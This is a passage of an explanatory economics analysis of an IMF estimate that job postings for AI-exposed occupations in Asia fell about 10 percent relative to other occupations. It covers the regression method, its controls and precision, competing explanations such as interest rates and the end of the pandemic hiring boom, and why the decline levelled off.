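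Surveys that ask workers what they do cast doubt on the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries at different income levels. They found that even in highly exposed occupations, workers in developing countries perform substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, which are the tasks generative AI mainly affects. For example, an office worker in a poor country may copy figures into a ledger, while a worker with the same job title in a rich country interprets them. The researchers conclude that the usual exposure scores systematically overstate generative AI's impact in developing countries.

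The ILO–NASK index only partly addresses this objection because it replaces American tasks with Polish ones, and Poland is also a high-income country. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used the survey results to adjust countries' exposure as well.

The IMF compares occupations within each country, so its comparison would hardly be affected if all scores in a poor country were too high by the same proportion, since the order of occupations would not change. But the surveys suggest that the overstatement may be greatest near the top of the scale. Suppose a typical exposed occupation scores 5.0 and a less exposed one 2.5, while the true figures in a poor country are 3.5 and 2.5. The real difference in exposure is then 1.0 instead of 2.5. If the effect on hiring is proportional to that difference, a 10 percent relative decline in a rich country would correspond to only 4 percent in the poor one,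 even if employers in both used AI equally.

This is a third possible reason why the effect looks small in Asia's low-income economies, besides lower AI use and patchy data on postings. It probably matters less in the IMF's data than in surveys of whole workforces, because the IMF's data lean toward formal, urban employers. A bank analyst in Manila, for example, may do much the same work as one in New York.

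## How did the IMF arrive at a fall of nearly 10 percent?

The IMF's economists compared job postings for occupations with higher and lower AI exposure scores within the same country, industry and month, and tracked the gap between them before and after ChatGPT's release. Lee, who gives the fullest description of the method, also mentions a control for how easily people can do the work from home.

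The basic calculation compares the changes in job postings for two groups, regardless of their starting levels. Suppose Thai banks advertise 200 programming vacancies a month before ChatGPT's release and 198 two years later, while their ads for security guards rise from 100 to 110. Programming postings have fallen by only 1 percent, but relative to postings for guards they have fallen by 10 percent, because 0.99 ÷ 1.10 = 0.90. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. An event study repeats the calculation for every month to show when the gap opened. Liu, Wang and Yu used both methods on 285 million US postings, also comparing postings before and after ChatGPT's release.

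### The estimating equation

The IMF's economists had to make this comparison for many occupations in 19 economies at once. The usual tool is a regression, which estimates several influences on a number together. Lee describes the comparison only in words. The equation below is a standard way to write it, and the IMF's own version may differ in its details:

ln(Pₒₙₛₜ) = αₒₙₛ + δₙₛₜ + βₜ × Exposureₒ + γₜ × Remoteₒ + εₒₙₛₜ

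P is the number of postings for occupation *o* in country *n*, industry *s* and month *t* (for example, programmers at Thai banks in March 2025), and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Term | What it stands for | What it removes from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| αₒₙₛ | The usual level of postings for an occupation in one country and industry | Permanent differences, such as hospitals always advertising for more nurses than programmers |
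| δₙₛₜ | Conditions that all occupations in one country, industry and month share | Recessions, seasonal hiring, an industry's move to online recruiting |
| γₜ × Remoteₒ | Changes in hiring for work that people can do from home | The rise and fall of remote work |
| βₜ × Exposureₒ | The gap in month *t* that goes with AI exposure | Nothing, since this is the result |
| εₒₙₛₜ | Everything else that affects postings | Nothing, and it makes the result less certain |

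Because of the logarithm, each term multiplies the number of postings by a factor. For the programmers at Thai banks, leaving remote work aside, the calculation is 200 × 1.10 × 0.90 = 198. Here 200 is their usual number of postings, 1.10 is the banks' overall growth in hiring, and 0.90 is the factor associated with exposure, which corresponds to a β of −0.105. Economists normally set β to zero for a month just before the event, so its value in any other month shows the change relative to that month.

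Many cells would contain no postings, which is a practical difficulty because zero has no logarithm. With the 20 industries and seven years of monthly data assumed earlier, 19 economies give about 32,000 combinations of country, industry and month. Splitting each among 400 occupations gives nearly 13 million cells, with an average of about three postings per cell. If the economists dropped the empty cells, they would lose the cases where employers had stopped advertising altogether, and could understate a decline. They could avoid this by using broader occupations, or a Poisson regression, which works with the counts directly and accepts zeros. Lee does not say which approach they took.

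### What the controls remove

Comparing occupations within an industry matters because exposed occupations cluster in certain industries. In the invented example below, software companies mostly advertise exposed jobs and hospitals mostly advertise less exposed ones. A slump cuts all hiring at software companies by 30 percent. The last column adds a 10 percent fall in exposed postings in both industries.

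| Monthly postings | Before | After the slump | After the slump and the 10 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies, more exposed | 800 | 560 | 504 |
| Software companies, less exposed | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Hospitals, more exposed | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Hospitals, less exposed | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| **Relative change, both industries pooled** | | **−19%** | **−27%** |
| **Relative change within each industry** | | **0%** | **−10%** |

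In a comparison of totals, a 19 percent fall that came entirely from the slump would look like an effect of exposure. Comparing within each industry removes the slump's effect and leaves only the 10 percent fall. Comparing within the same country and month also removes the effects of a national recession or a holiday season.

This control can also remove part of AI's real effect. If companies replace outside call centers with chatbots, a call center operator in Manila loses business and hires fewer agents, security guards and drivers. The comparison within the industry measures only how much further postings for agents fell than those for guards and drivers. It excludes the decline that all three share, as if it were an ordinary business downturn. For industries that AI hurts as a whole, the estimate would be too small.

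The study also controls for remote work, because people can do many exposed jobs, such as programming and accounting, from home. Employers advertised many such jobs during the pandemic, and some later called their staff back to the office. Suppose 80 percent of exposed postings but only 20 percent of the others are for jobs people can do from home, and postings for those jobs fall by 10 percent regardless of exposure. Out of 1,000 postings in each group, 920 exposed and 980 less exposed ones would remain. Exposed postings would show a relative decline of about 6 percent that AI did not cause.

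With the control, the economists in effect compare exposed and less exposed occupations that are equally suited to remote work. The control's effect has to vary from month to month, as γₜ does here, because an occupation's suitability for remote work hardly changes, and a constant effect would already be part of its usual level of postings. The control works less well the more AI exposure and suitability for remote work overlap. If every exposed occupation were remote and no other occupation were, the economists could not separate the two effects. The estimate therefore relies heavily on occupations that have one trait without the other, such as bank tellers, who do exposed work at a counter.

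Neither control makes the groups alike in other ways. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that highly educated workers tend to work in more exposed occupations. If employers within an industry cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, that drop would still appear in the equation as an effect of exposure.

### When the two groups separated

Before November 2022, hiring for the two groups moved almost together, and βₜ in the equation was close to zero. It apparently stayed near zero through most of 2023 and turned negative in 2024 and 2025.

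The months before ChatGPT test the method. If postings for exposed occupations were already falling behind, the later gap could be the old trend continuing. The test is more useful when it covers more months. Liu and colleagues' data begin in 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT. AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) applies the same methods to 555 million postings from 84 countries, but its data begin in 2021, which leaves less than two years for comparison, during a pandemic that had upset normal hiring. (AMRO monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.) Lee gives no starting date for the IMF's data.

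Because of the slow start, it also matters whether the 10 percent is the gap at the end of the period or the average gap over all the months since ChatGPT's release. Suppose the gap stayed at zero through 2023, widened steadily to 10 percent by June 2025, and then held there until April 2026. The average gap over the full 41 months would be just under 5 percent. If the published 10 percent were the average, a path of the same shape would have ended at about 21 percent.

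The first meaning is much more likely because it fits both the flat line Lee describes and 林's report that Kirti placed the whole decline in 2024 and 2025.

### How precise is the estimate?

Lee, webindia123 and Georgieva give no decimal place, standard error or confidence interval, so it is unclear how far the true figure could be from 10 percent. Their wording varies between nearly 10 and about 10 percent, perhaps because a β of −0.10 on a log scale is a fall of 9.5 percent, which an economist could reasonably describe either way.

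The margin of error depends more on the number of occupations than on the number of postings, because all postings for an occupation have the same exposure score. A million more programmer postings would show more precisely what happened to programming, but not whether the same thing happened in other exposed occupations.

As a rough illustration, suppose there are 200 more exposed and 200 less exposed occupations. Employers' demand for individual occupations changes for many reasons, so suppose also that the changes within each group have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20 percentage points. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 2 points, and an estimated fall of 10 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 14 percent. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the interval would run from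 about 2 to 18 percent, and the fall could be anything from trivial to severe.

Data from 19 economies help only if they provide separate evidence. When a worldwide technology downturn hits programmers in Singapore, India and Vietnam together, the three declines reflect one event. Economists can allow for this by treating all postings for an occupation, across countries, as a single cluster when they calculate the standard error. This usually widens the confidence interval.

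The cutoff between the groups is also unknown. Webindia123 refers to "more exposed" occupations, which could mean half of them, while Georgieva's "highly AI-exposed occupations" sounds like a smaller group. AMRO's announcement is more specific, comparing occupations above and below the median vulnerability to substitution. If the IMF's economists used a continuous score instead of a cutoff, they might have found, for example, that postings fell by 5 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. The change in postings would then differ by about 10 percent between occupations two standard deviations apart, and by about 19 percent between those four apart.

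Robustness checks, in which economists repeat the estimate with different choices, would show how much those choices matter. Lee mentions only one of them, the control for remote work, and does not say what the estimate is without it. Leaving out programmers would be especially informative, given how often Kirti used them as the example. If programmers made up a fifth of exposed postings and fell by 30 percent while the rest fell by 5 percent, the whole group would fall by 10 percent. The decline would be half as large without programmers, so one occupation would account for most of the IMF's result. Leaving out the largest economies one at a time would show whether a single country produced the result.

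### Growth and contraction give the same answer

The growing and shrinking economies invented at the start show what the equation leaves out. In each, the more exposed group begins with 1,000 postings and ends up 10 percent behind the other group. The equation splits its result into two factors:

- **Growing economy:** 1,000 × 1.20 × 0.90 = 1,080
- **Shrinking economy:** 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 720

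The first factor, 1.20 or 0.80, is δ, which represents the conditions that both groups share. The second, 0.90 in both cases, is the effect associated with exposure. The economists estimate δ only to remove it. This keeps recessions and changes in how many websites the data supplier covers from distorting the result, but it also removes the information about whether hiring rose or fell.

Economists would have to look at total postings or official employment statistics to find out which case applies. For the United States, Liberty Street Economics reports that overall hiring has slowed since ChatGPT's release, and separately tests whether postings for exposed occupations fell more than other postings.

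Short versions of the IMF's finding often leave out this distinction. Georgieva's statement that demand has "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations" doesn't include a comparison group, and neither does Kirti's figure in Liu's report for Xinhua. Employers in the growing economy posted 8 percent more ads for these occupations than before, but a reader could easily take either statement to mean that they posted 10 percent fewer.

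If AI has not affected the less exposed occupations, their growth shows what would have happened to the exposed occupations without AI, and the 10 percent is the share of ads lost because of AI. In the growing economy, employers would have posted 1,200 ads for exposed jobs instead of 1,080, a loss of 120. In the shrinking economy, the loss is 80. Lee reports that the IMF's projections assume AI has not affected the less exposed occupations, and that the chapter calls this assumption conservative.

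### When demand moves between the groups

The assumption fails if AI also changes hiring in the less exposed group. An employer that saves money on programmers might use it to hire technicians or sales staff who meet customers in person. If each group starts with 1,000 postings and 50 move from the exposed group to the less exposed one, the groups end up with 950 and 1,050. Exposed postings fell by only 5 percent and the total did not change, but the relative decline is 9.5 percent because each move counts as both a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

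Demand in the two groups can also fall together. A company that needs fewer office workers may also need fewer cleaners and canteen cooks. If AI cuts exposed postings from 1,000 to 828 and the others from 1,000 to 920, the relative decline is 10 percent, even though exposed postings fell by 17 percent and the others by 8 percent. The relative figure then understates the total loss of postings, which is presumably why the IMF calls its assumption conservative.

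Job seekers could also widen the measured gap between the two groups. If people who cannot find programming work apply for less exposed jobs, employers offering those jobs have more applicants to choose from and may expand. There is little sign of this so far. Lee reports that only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and that the study found no shift toward less exposed occupations. This evidence doesn't rule out employers redirecting their hiring budgets, because they can do so without any worker changing occupation.

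Demand can also move between industries. If banks cut their programming ads from 200 to 180 and pay an IT services company to do the work, and IT companies raise their programming ads from 2,000 to 2,020, the total number of ads stays the same. But if less exposed postings are steady and the regression gives both industries equal weight, the 10 percent fall and the 1 percent rise average out to a decline of nearly 5 percent. If it gives every posting equal weight, the decline is close to zero. This is a realistic concern in countries with large IT services industries, such as India and the Philippines.

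## How much of the fall was caused by AI?

The IMF's regression measures how the change in postings varied with occupations' exposure to AI. To call the result an effect of AI, economists have to assume parallel trends, meaning that postings for more and less exposed occupations would have kept moving together if nobody had released generative AI. If that assumption holds, AI caused the whole relative decline of nearly 10 percent.

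If something else also affected the two groups differently, AI's effect was smaller or larger than the relative fall of about 10 percent. If exposed postings would have fallen by 4 percent relative to the others without AI, AI lowered them by only another 6 percent, because 0.96 × 0.94 is about 0.90. If they would have risen by 4 percent, AI lowered them by about 13 percent.

AI probably caused some of the fall, but there is no good estimate of how much. The IMF's controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations. Lee warns against blaming AI for the whole fall, because interest rates were high and growth was slowing in 2024 and 2025, when the gap opened.

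### What the years before ChatGPT can show

The two groups moved almost together until November 2022, so a long-running shift away from office work is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that another shock hit one group harder after that date.

The comparison can also miss a slow trend. If exposed postings were already falling by 1 percent a year and the monthly estimates had a margin of error of 3 points, economists would see no clear gap before ChatGPT. But over the 41 months to April 2026, that trend would account for more than 3 of the 10 points.

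In the United States and Britain, postings for more and less exposed occupations did not move together before ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics found that US postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear extra break after the release. For Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that exposed occupations had relatively many job ads in the late 2010s and lost that lead during the pandemic, before the break and decline after 2022.

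Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with Asia. Liberty Street Economics controlled for permanent differences between occupations and changes in hiring across the whole economy, but not for slumps in particular industries. A slump in US technology or finance would therefore create a gap in its results, while the IMF's comparison within industries would remove most of that gap. Asian employers may also have behaved differently.

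### Higher interest rates

When central banks raise interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive and companies postpone expansion. If this caused the fall in job postings in AI-exposed occupations, the decline should begin soon after rates rise, be steepest in industries that depend on outside finance, and fade once rates come down.

The US evidence fits the first two predictions. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) analyzed 238 million US postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Ads for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

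About 38 percent of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Millet consider these industries the most sensitive to the cost of capital. They also found that job ads for exposed occupations fell more than others in the slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the same data can check when the postings peaked.

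*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

The IMF study also tried to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. A regression without interest rates showed a large, highly significant effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. When the regression allowed the Federal Reserve's policy rate to affect exposed and less exposed occupations differently, the effect of exposure was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation in risk.

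This result is less decisive than it sounds. The United States has only one policy rate, which was high for much of the period after ChatGPT's release, so a regression can hardly separate the effects of the release from those of high rates. Unemployment claims also record lost jobs, so they don't rise when a company stops advertising for junior programmers but keeps the ones it has.

Frank and colleagues' second data set, of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, covers hiring. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start out in highly exposed jobs, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

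*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the main reply. It uses estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in different occupations reacts to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI. Young workers' employment fell by more than average in the most exposed occupations, whether or not those occupations were sensitive to interest rates.

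Iscenko and Millet use the same research by Zens and colleagues to argue nearly the opposite, that interest rate rises hit workers harder if their tasks are easily automated. Both claims can be true if the tasks that older machines automate, such as routine factory work, differ from those exposed to generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the data on interest rate sensitivity are less detailed than the exposure scores and do not separate young workers from older ones.

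In their other test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers within the same company and month, which removes the effect of any company-wide hiring freeze, whatever its cause. The decline among young workers in exposed occupations then becomes significant in 2024 rather than late 2022, and reaches about 16 percent by October 2025. They conclude that the earlier declines came at least partly from causes other than AI. This stricter comparison dates the US decline to about when the gap opened in Asia.

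Newer payroll data, which run to mid-2026, show a shortfall of about 19 percent. Frank and colleagues note that the shortfall remains when the researchers control for interest rate exposure but shrinks when they control for education. The IMF does not report controlling for education, so a weak market for graduates could also explain some of its result.

Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used that interval to separate the effects of the two events in 4.6 million Swedish job ads. Ads for highly exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the first rate rise. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

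A shock that began before ChatGPT can therefore produce a gap as large as the one the IMF found. It is less clear that higher interest rates were that shock. Lodefalk and colleagues also found no correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, so higher rates should have reduced ads by about the same proportion in more and less exposed occupations. Another change in the spring of 2022, such as the end of the boom in technology hiring, may explain the relative fall better.

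The IMF's comparison within industries removes any effect interest rates had on an industry as a whole, but not effects that differed between occupations in the same industry. For example, a bank that faces higher funding costs may postpone a new app and the job ads for programmers to build it, but still replace security guards who leave.

Interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause in Asia, because the two groups apparently moved together through most of 2023, by which time much of the worldwide rise in rates was over. Rates could explain the gap only with a long delay, for example if companies felt the increase only when they renewed old loans.

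### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when work and shopping moved online. As hiring returned to normal, ads for programmers would have fallen even without AI. Frank and colleagues point out that US postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then dropped sharply. They also mention a US tax change from 2022 that required companies to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of immediately. Its effect on employment is unproven, and it would not easily explain a decline across Asia.

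If the gap is a correction after a hiring boom, postings in AI-exposed occupations should first have risen faster than other postings and then fallen back. The fall should be concentrated in technology and end once hiring is back to normal. The Asian data don't seem to show the faster rise, since the two groups moved almost together before November 2022. That evidence is weaker if the data begin only in 2021, because exposed postings may already have been unusually high by then, in which case the economists would have mistaken the boom for normal hiring.

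The IMF's industry comparison removes more of a technology slump if the economists define industries narrowly. If they put app developers and telephone companies in the same industry, a slump among app developers would look like an effect of exposure to AI, as the slump at software companies did in the earlier example that pooled them with hospitals.

The boom also favored work that people can do from home, and the control for remote work may not fully separate this from AI exposure. *Nine Raters, One Index* reports a correlation of 0.82 between remote work and AI exposure across British occupations. If the IMF's exposure scores are as strongly correlated with remote work, only about a third of their variation is independent of it. The standard error of the estimated effect of AI exposure would then be about 75 percent larger than if the two were uncorrelated.

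Other US research suggests that the decline extends beyond technology. In their original payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they excluded technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations that have similar workforces but whose exposure to AI rose by different amounts. It finds the decline among young workers mainly in office support and customer service, not in technical occupations, and the decline is largest in the most recent periods. A correction in programmer hiring would not explain why companies hire fewer young customer service agents.

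### Weak business services and offshoring

Consultancies, advertising agencies and IT contractors hire less when their corporate clients cut budgets. That should reduce postings for most occupations at these firms, and the IMF's industry comparison would remove the part of the fall that those occupations share. But a consultancy with fewer contracts may need fewer consultants and just as many drivers. A manufacturer that cuts its marketing budget will also advertise fewer marketing jobs, even though it is in a different industry.

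Company accounts could help distinguish the effect of AI from that of weak demand. Weak demand should reduce sales along with hiring, whereas a company that uses AI to do more of its work can hire fewer people and still sell as much as before.

When a bank in Singapore offshores its accounting to Manila, it advertises fewer accounting jobs at home and more in the Philippines. The IMF's controls do not remove this effect, because offshoring changes the mix of occupations within an industry in each country. But offshoring should reduce postings in some Asian economies and increase them in others, and these changes would at least partly cancel out in an estimate that pools the economies.

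Offshoring could explain a decline across the region only if work left the 19 economies altogether, or moved from countries with a large weight in the estimate to countries with a small one. Asia also receives much of the office work that American and European companies send abroad, so more offshoring to Asia would raise postings in AI-exposed occupations there and hide part of AI's effect.

### Cutting hiring in expectation of AI

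Employers may also stop advertising for work that they think AI will soon do. AI would then be a cause of the fall without having replaced anyone's work yet. If so, postings should drop even at companies that hardly use AI, and recover if AI does less than employers expected. The IMF's regression can't control for this effect, because employers would expect the most from AI in the occupations with high exposure scores.

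An experiment that Frank and colleagues describe casts some doubt on this explanation. Employers at first underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. When researchers showed them evidence of AI's abilities, they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead. Their actual hiring may differ from their stated plans.

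Asking companies why they are hiring less would not be enough to show how much of the fall AI caused. Some executives blame AI for cuts that are really due to overhiring during the pandemic or a need to save money, a practice known as "AI washing".

### Why did the gap open only in 2024?

Slow adoption is a plausible reason for the delay. Iscenko and Millet note that OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software until March 2023, and released a version with security assurances for businesses that August. In late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of US businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services. Iscenko and Millet use this timeline to argue that AI could not have caused the fall in US hiring in 2022 and early 2023. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out an effect that begins in 2024.

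However, AI adoption seems too low to explain such a large effect. Only 12 percent of large US businesses were using AI by the third quarter of 2025. If adoption was similar in Asia and only the companies using AI cut their hiring, those companies would have had to advertise over 80 percent fewer exposed jobs to produce an overall fall of 10 percent. That is hard to believe, especially since Asian firms that ask for AI skills have increased their hiring faster than others.

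The survey question is narrow and probably misses many employees who use AI on their own initiative, so real use may be much higher. If it isn't, a 10 percent fall would mean that many employers cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

The delay also weakens the event study. Few other events could have explained a gap that opened in December 2022, but many things changed for Asian employers over the next three years. Frank and colleagues also point out that AI models were improving before ChatGPT's release and improved faster afterwards, so the release mainly marks when the public noticed. An effect of AI could therefore begin in 2023, 2024 or 2025, which makes it hard to disprove from the timing alone.

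### Tests that could separate the causes

The most useful evidence would come from similar companies that adopted AI at different times. For example, suppose one of two Manila banks with the same size and hiring record gives its staff AI tools in 2024, and the other waits until 2026. If AI reduces demand for exposed workers, ads for analysts should fall relative to ads for guards in 2024 at the first bank but not at the second. A weak economy, by contrast, would affect both banks in the same year.

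Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger made this kind of comparison using data on about 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. According to a summary by Lodefalk and colleagues, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment barely changed. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment in the same data had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

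Companies also choose whether to adopt AI. Growing companies may be more willing to invest in it, and struggling ones may use it to save on wages, so adopters might have hired differently even without it. To separate out AI's effect, researchers would need differences in adoption that are unrelated to companies' hiring plans, and language could provide some. If AI tools worked well in English before they worked well in Thai or Vietnamese, an effect of AI should appear later at companies that work in those languages.

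Where postings name the employer, the IMF's economists could also compare occupations within the same employer and month. Lodefalk and colleagues did this with Swedish payroll records and found that, by the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The job ads had not clearly shown this effect.

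The effect of interest rates is easier to test with 19 economies than with one. The Bank of Japan kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024, and China's central bank cut rates while the Federal Reserve was raising them. If postings in AI-exposed occupations fell as far behind other postings in Japan and China as they did in countries where rates rose steeply, such as India and the Philippines, domestic interest rates could not be the main cause.

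Another test could compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily AI can replace workers, as Liu and colleagues did with US postings. Interest rates or a hiring correction could still affect these occupations differently, but there is no obvious reason why either would reduce hiring most where AI can most easily replace workers.

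## Why did the decline stop deepening?

In the IMF's Asian data, which cover 19 economies, postings for more exposed occupations fell by nearly 10 percent relative to less exposed ones during 2024 and 2025. The gap then stayed about the same until the data end in April 2026, so employers did not return to their earlier hiring pattern. If AI caused much of the fall, the gap might be expected to keep growing as AI improved.

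A longer flat stretch would be stronger evidence that the decline stopped deepening, but neither Lee nor bangkokbiznews gives the month when it began. Suppose the gap widened steadily from January 2024 and reached 10 percent in June 2025. At the same pace it would have passed 15 percent by April 2026, and economists would almost certainly have noticed the difference. But if it reached 10 percent only in December 2025, four more months at the same pace would have brought it to just under 12 percent. With a margin of error of a few points, economists could not tell that increase from a halt. Webindia123 writes that the decline "appears to have stabilised", and that caution seems right because the length of the flat stretch is unknown.

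### From tasks of an hour to tasks of a day

The IMF's economists compared the postings with METR's measurements of what AI can do. Kirti described three stages in the Bangkok talk, according to bangkokbiznews. The early ChatGPT could do tasks that take a person seconds, such as answering a basic mathematics question. Later models could find and fix errors in computer code, which might take a person an hour. Current ones can do a day's work, such as building a statistical model to identify what drives a company's sales. The fall in hiring reportedly appeared at about the one-hour stage and did not deepen at the one-day stage.

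METR calls the measure behind this comparison a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fitted a curve that relates a task's length to a model's chance of completing it:

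Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. If *b* is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with an 8-hour horizon completes 80 percent of 2-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. These hours always measure how long a person would take, and the model itself may need only minutes.

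In METR's newest figures, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In early January 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest models, was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

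The table shows these figures next to the postings. Its figures for the two dates without a measurement are estimates based on an assumed doubling every 3.6 to 4 months.

| Date | Time horizon of the best models | Gap in Asian postings |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Roughly 6 to 8 minutes (calculated) | Opening, or about to open |
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | Probably still widening |
| January 2026 | About 5 hours | Probably close to 10 percent |
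| April 2026 | Roughly 10 to 12 hours (calculated) | Nearly 10 percent, end of the data |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | No data |

On this timeline, AI became able to do an eight-hour day's work in February or March 2026. The claim that hiring held up after that therefore rests on one to three months of postings. Employers need longer than that to try a new model, reorganize the work and change their recruitment plans. The data are better evidence about the period when AI went from doing one hour of work to doing five, which is still a large improvement. They don't cover the stronger models of the summer and autumn.

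It is also somewhat unclear when the decline started. If the gap began to open early in 2024, the best models at that time could do tasks of several minutes, and the decline was already well under way when they reached one-hour tasks.

Even over a longer period, there would be little reason to expect hiring to fall in step with time horizons. An employer who wants to leave work to AI without checking it needs the AI to succeed much more than half the time. With the same simple curve, a model with a one-hour horizon reaches 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds, and a model with an eight-hour horizon only on tasks of about 5 minutes, so someone still needs to check most of what either model does.

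The effect of longer task horizons also depends on the mix of tasks in an occupation. A customer service agent may never do anything that takes longer than an hour, so AI that can do day-long tasks instead of hour-long ones could take over little more of the job. A programmer has many tasks that take between an hour and a day. If hiring depended on longer horizons, the gap should have kept widening for programmers while it levelled off for customer service agents. The pooled figure cannot show whether this happened, because it combines occupations.

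Most of METR's tasks also differ from most work exposed to AI. The research organization Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but cautioned that other work may not have seen the same speedup. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a marketing manager or an auditor, AI may have improved much less since 2024 than the jump from an hour to a day suggests, which would make the flat line less puzzling.

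### People who do more with AI

The IMF's economists think the decline stopped deepening because employers still want people for this work but now expect them to use AI to get more done. They cite the growing number of postings that name AI skills and faster hiring at the firms that ask for them.

The explanation requires demand for the work itself to grow. Suppose AI makes a software company's programmers 25 percent more productive, so that each project takes 20 percent less of their time. If lower prices bring in 12.5 percent more projects, the company needs 10 percent fewer programmers, because 0.80 × 1.125 = 0.90. Better AI then raises productivity to 50 percent above its original level, so each project takes a third less time than it did at the start. The company's need for programmers will stay at 90 percent of the original level only if it now has 35 percent more projects than at the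 start.

For this to be true, customers must have responded weakly to cheaper software at first, and then strongly enough to match every further gain. That is possible, since people take a while to find new uses for something once it becomes cheap. If it happened, companies' output should be growing quickly while their hiring of exposed workers holds steady. This could be confirmed from company accounts, but not from job postings.

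New kinds of jobs could also have offset continuing losses elsewhere in the exposed group. Webindia123 cites new openings for people with AI skills as one important reason for the stabilization. For example, if AI eliminated 45 of 900 monthly ads for exposed occupations and employers added 45 for people who build AI agents, the total would stay at 900 even though substitution continued as before.

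About 6 percent of firms in the Asian data ask for AI skills. If they also placed 6 percent of the exposed ads, that would be 54 of the 900, and an offset of that size would require 45 of those to be additional jobs. The real share may well be higher, since Lee describes the 6 percent as a lower bound and large employers place more ads than small ones. Still, new AI jobs alone seem unlikely to have balanced heavy continuing losses.

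If they did, the number of ads that name no AI skill should have kept falling relative to ads in less exposed occupations. The IMF's economists could check this by separating ads that name an AI skill from those that don't, but an employer who adds "experience with AI tools" to an ad for an accountant moves it into the first group without creating a job. Counting job titles that hardly existed in 2022 would avoid some of this problem.

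### A single adjustment

Perhaps employers decided they could manage with fewer people once chatbots and coding assistants had made staff somewhat more productive, and later models have not yet changed that decision.

A one-time reduction in the workforce would not normally leave hiring 10 percent lower permanently. In the earlier example, an occupation has 100,000 workers, and 20 percent leave each year. If employers want to reduce the workforce to 95,000, they can cut hiring from 20,000 a year to 18,000 and reach that level in about three years. They then have to replace 19,000 leavers a year to stay there, so hiring recovers to 5 percent below its old level. Employers would keep hiring at 18,000 a year indefinitely only if they wanted a workforce 10 percent smaller.

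This reading therefore predicts a partial recovery in about 2027 or 2028 for a decline that began in 2024 or 2025. Occupations with high turnover should recover sooner. If 40 percent of workers left each year, employers who cut hiring by 10 percent would reach the smaller workforce in less than a year and a half. Call centers would be a good test, because their workers tend to leave quickly. If postings recovered there but stayed low in professions with lower turnover, that would favor the single adjustment over the IMF's explanation. The lack of any recovery by April 2026 is only slight evidence against the single adjustment, because it was too early for most occupations to recover.

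### Slow adoption

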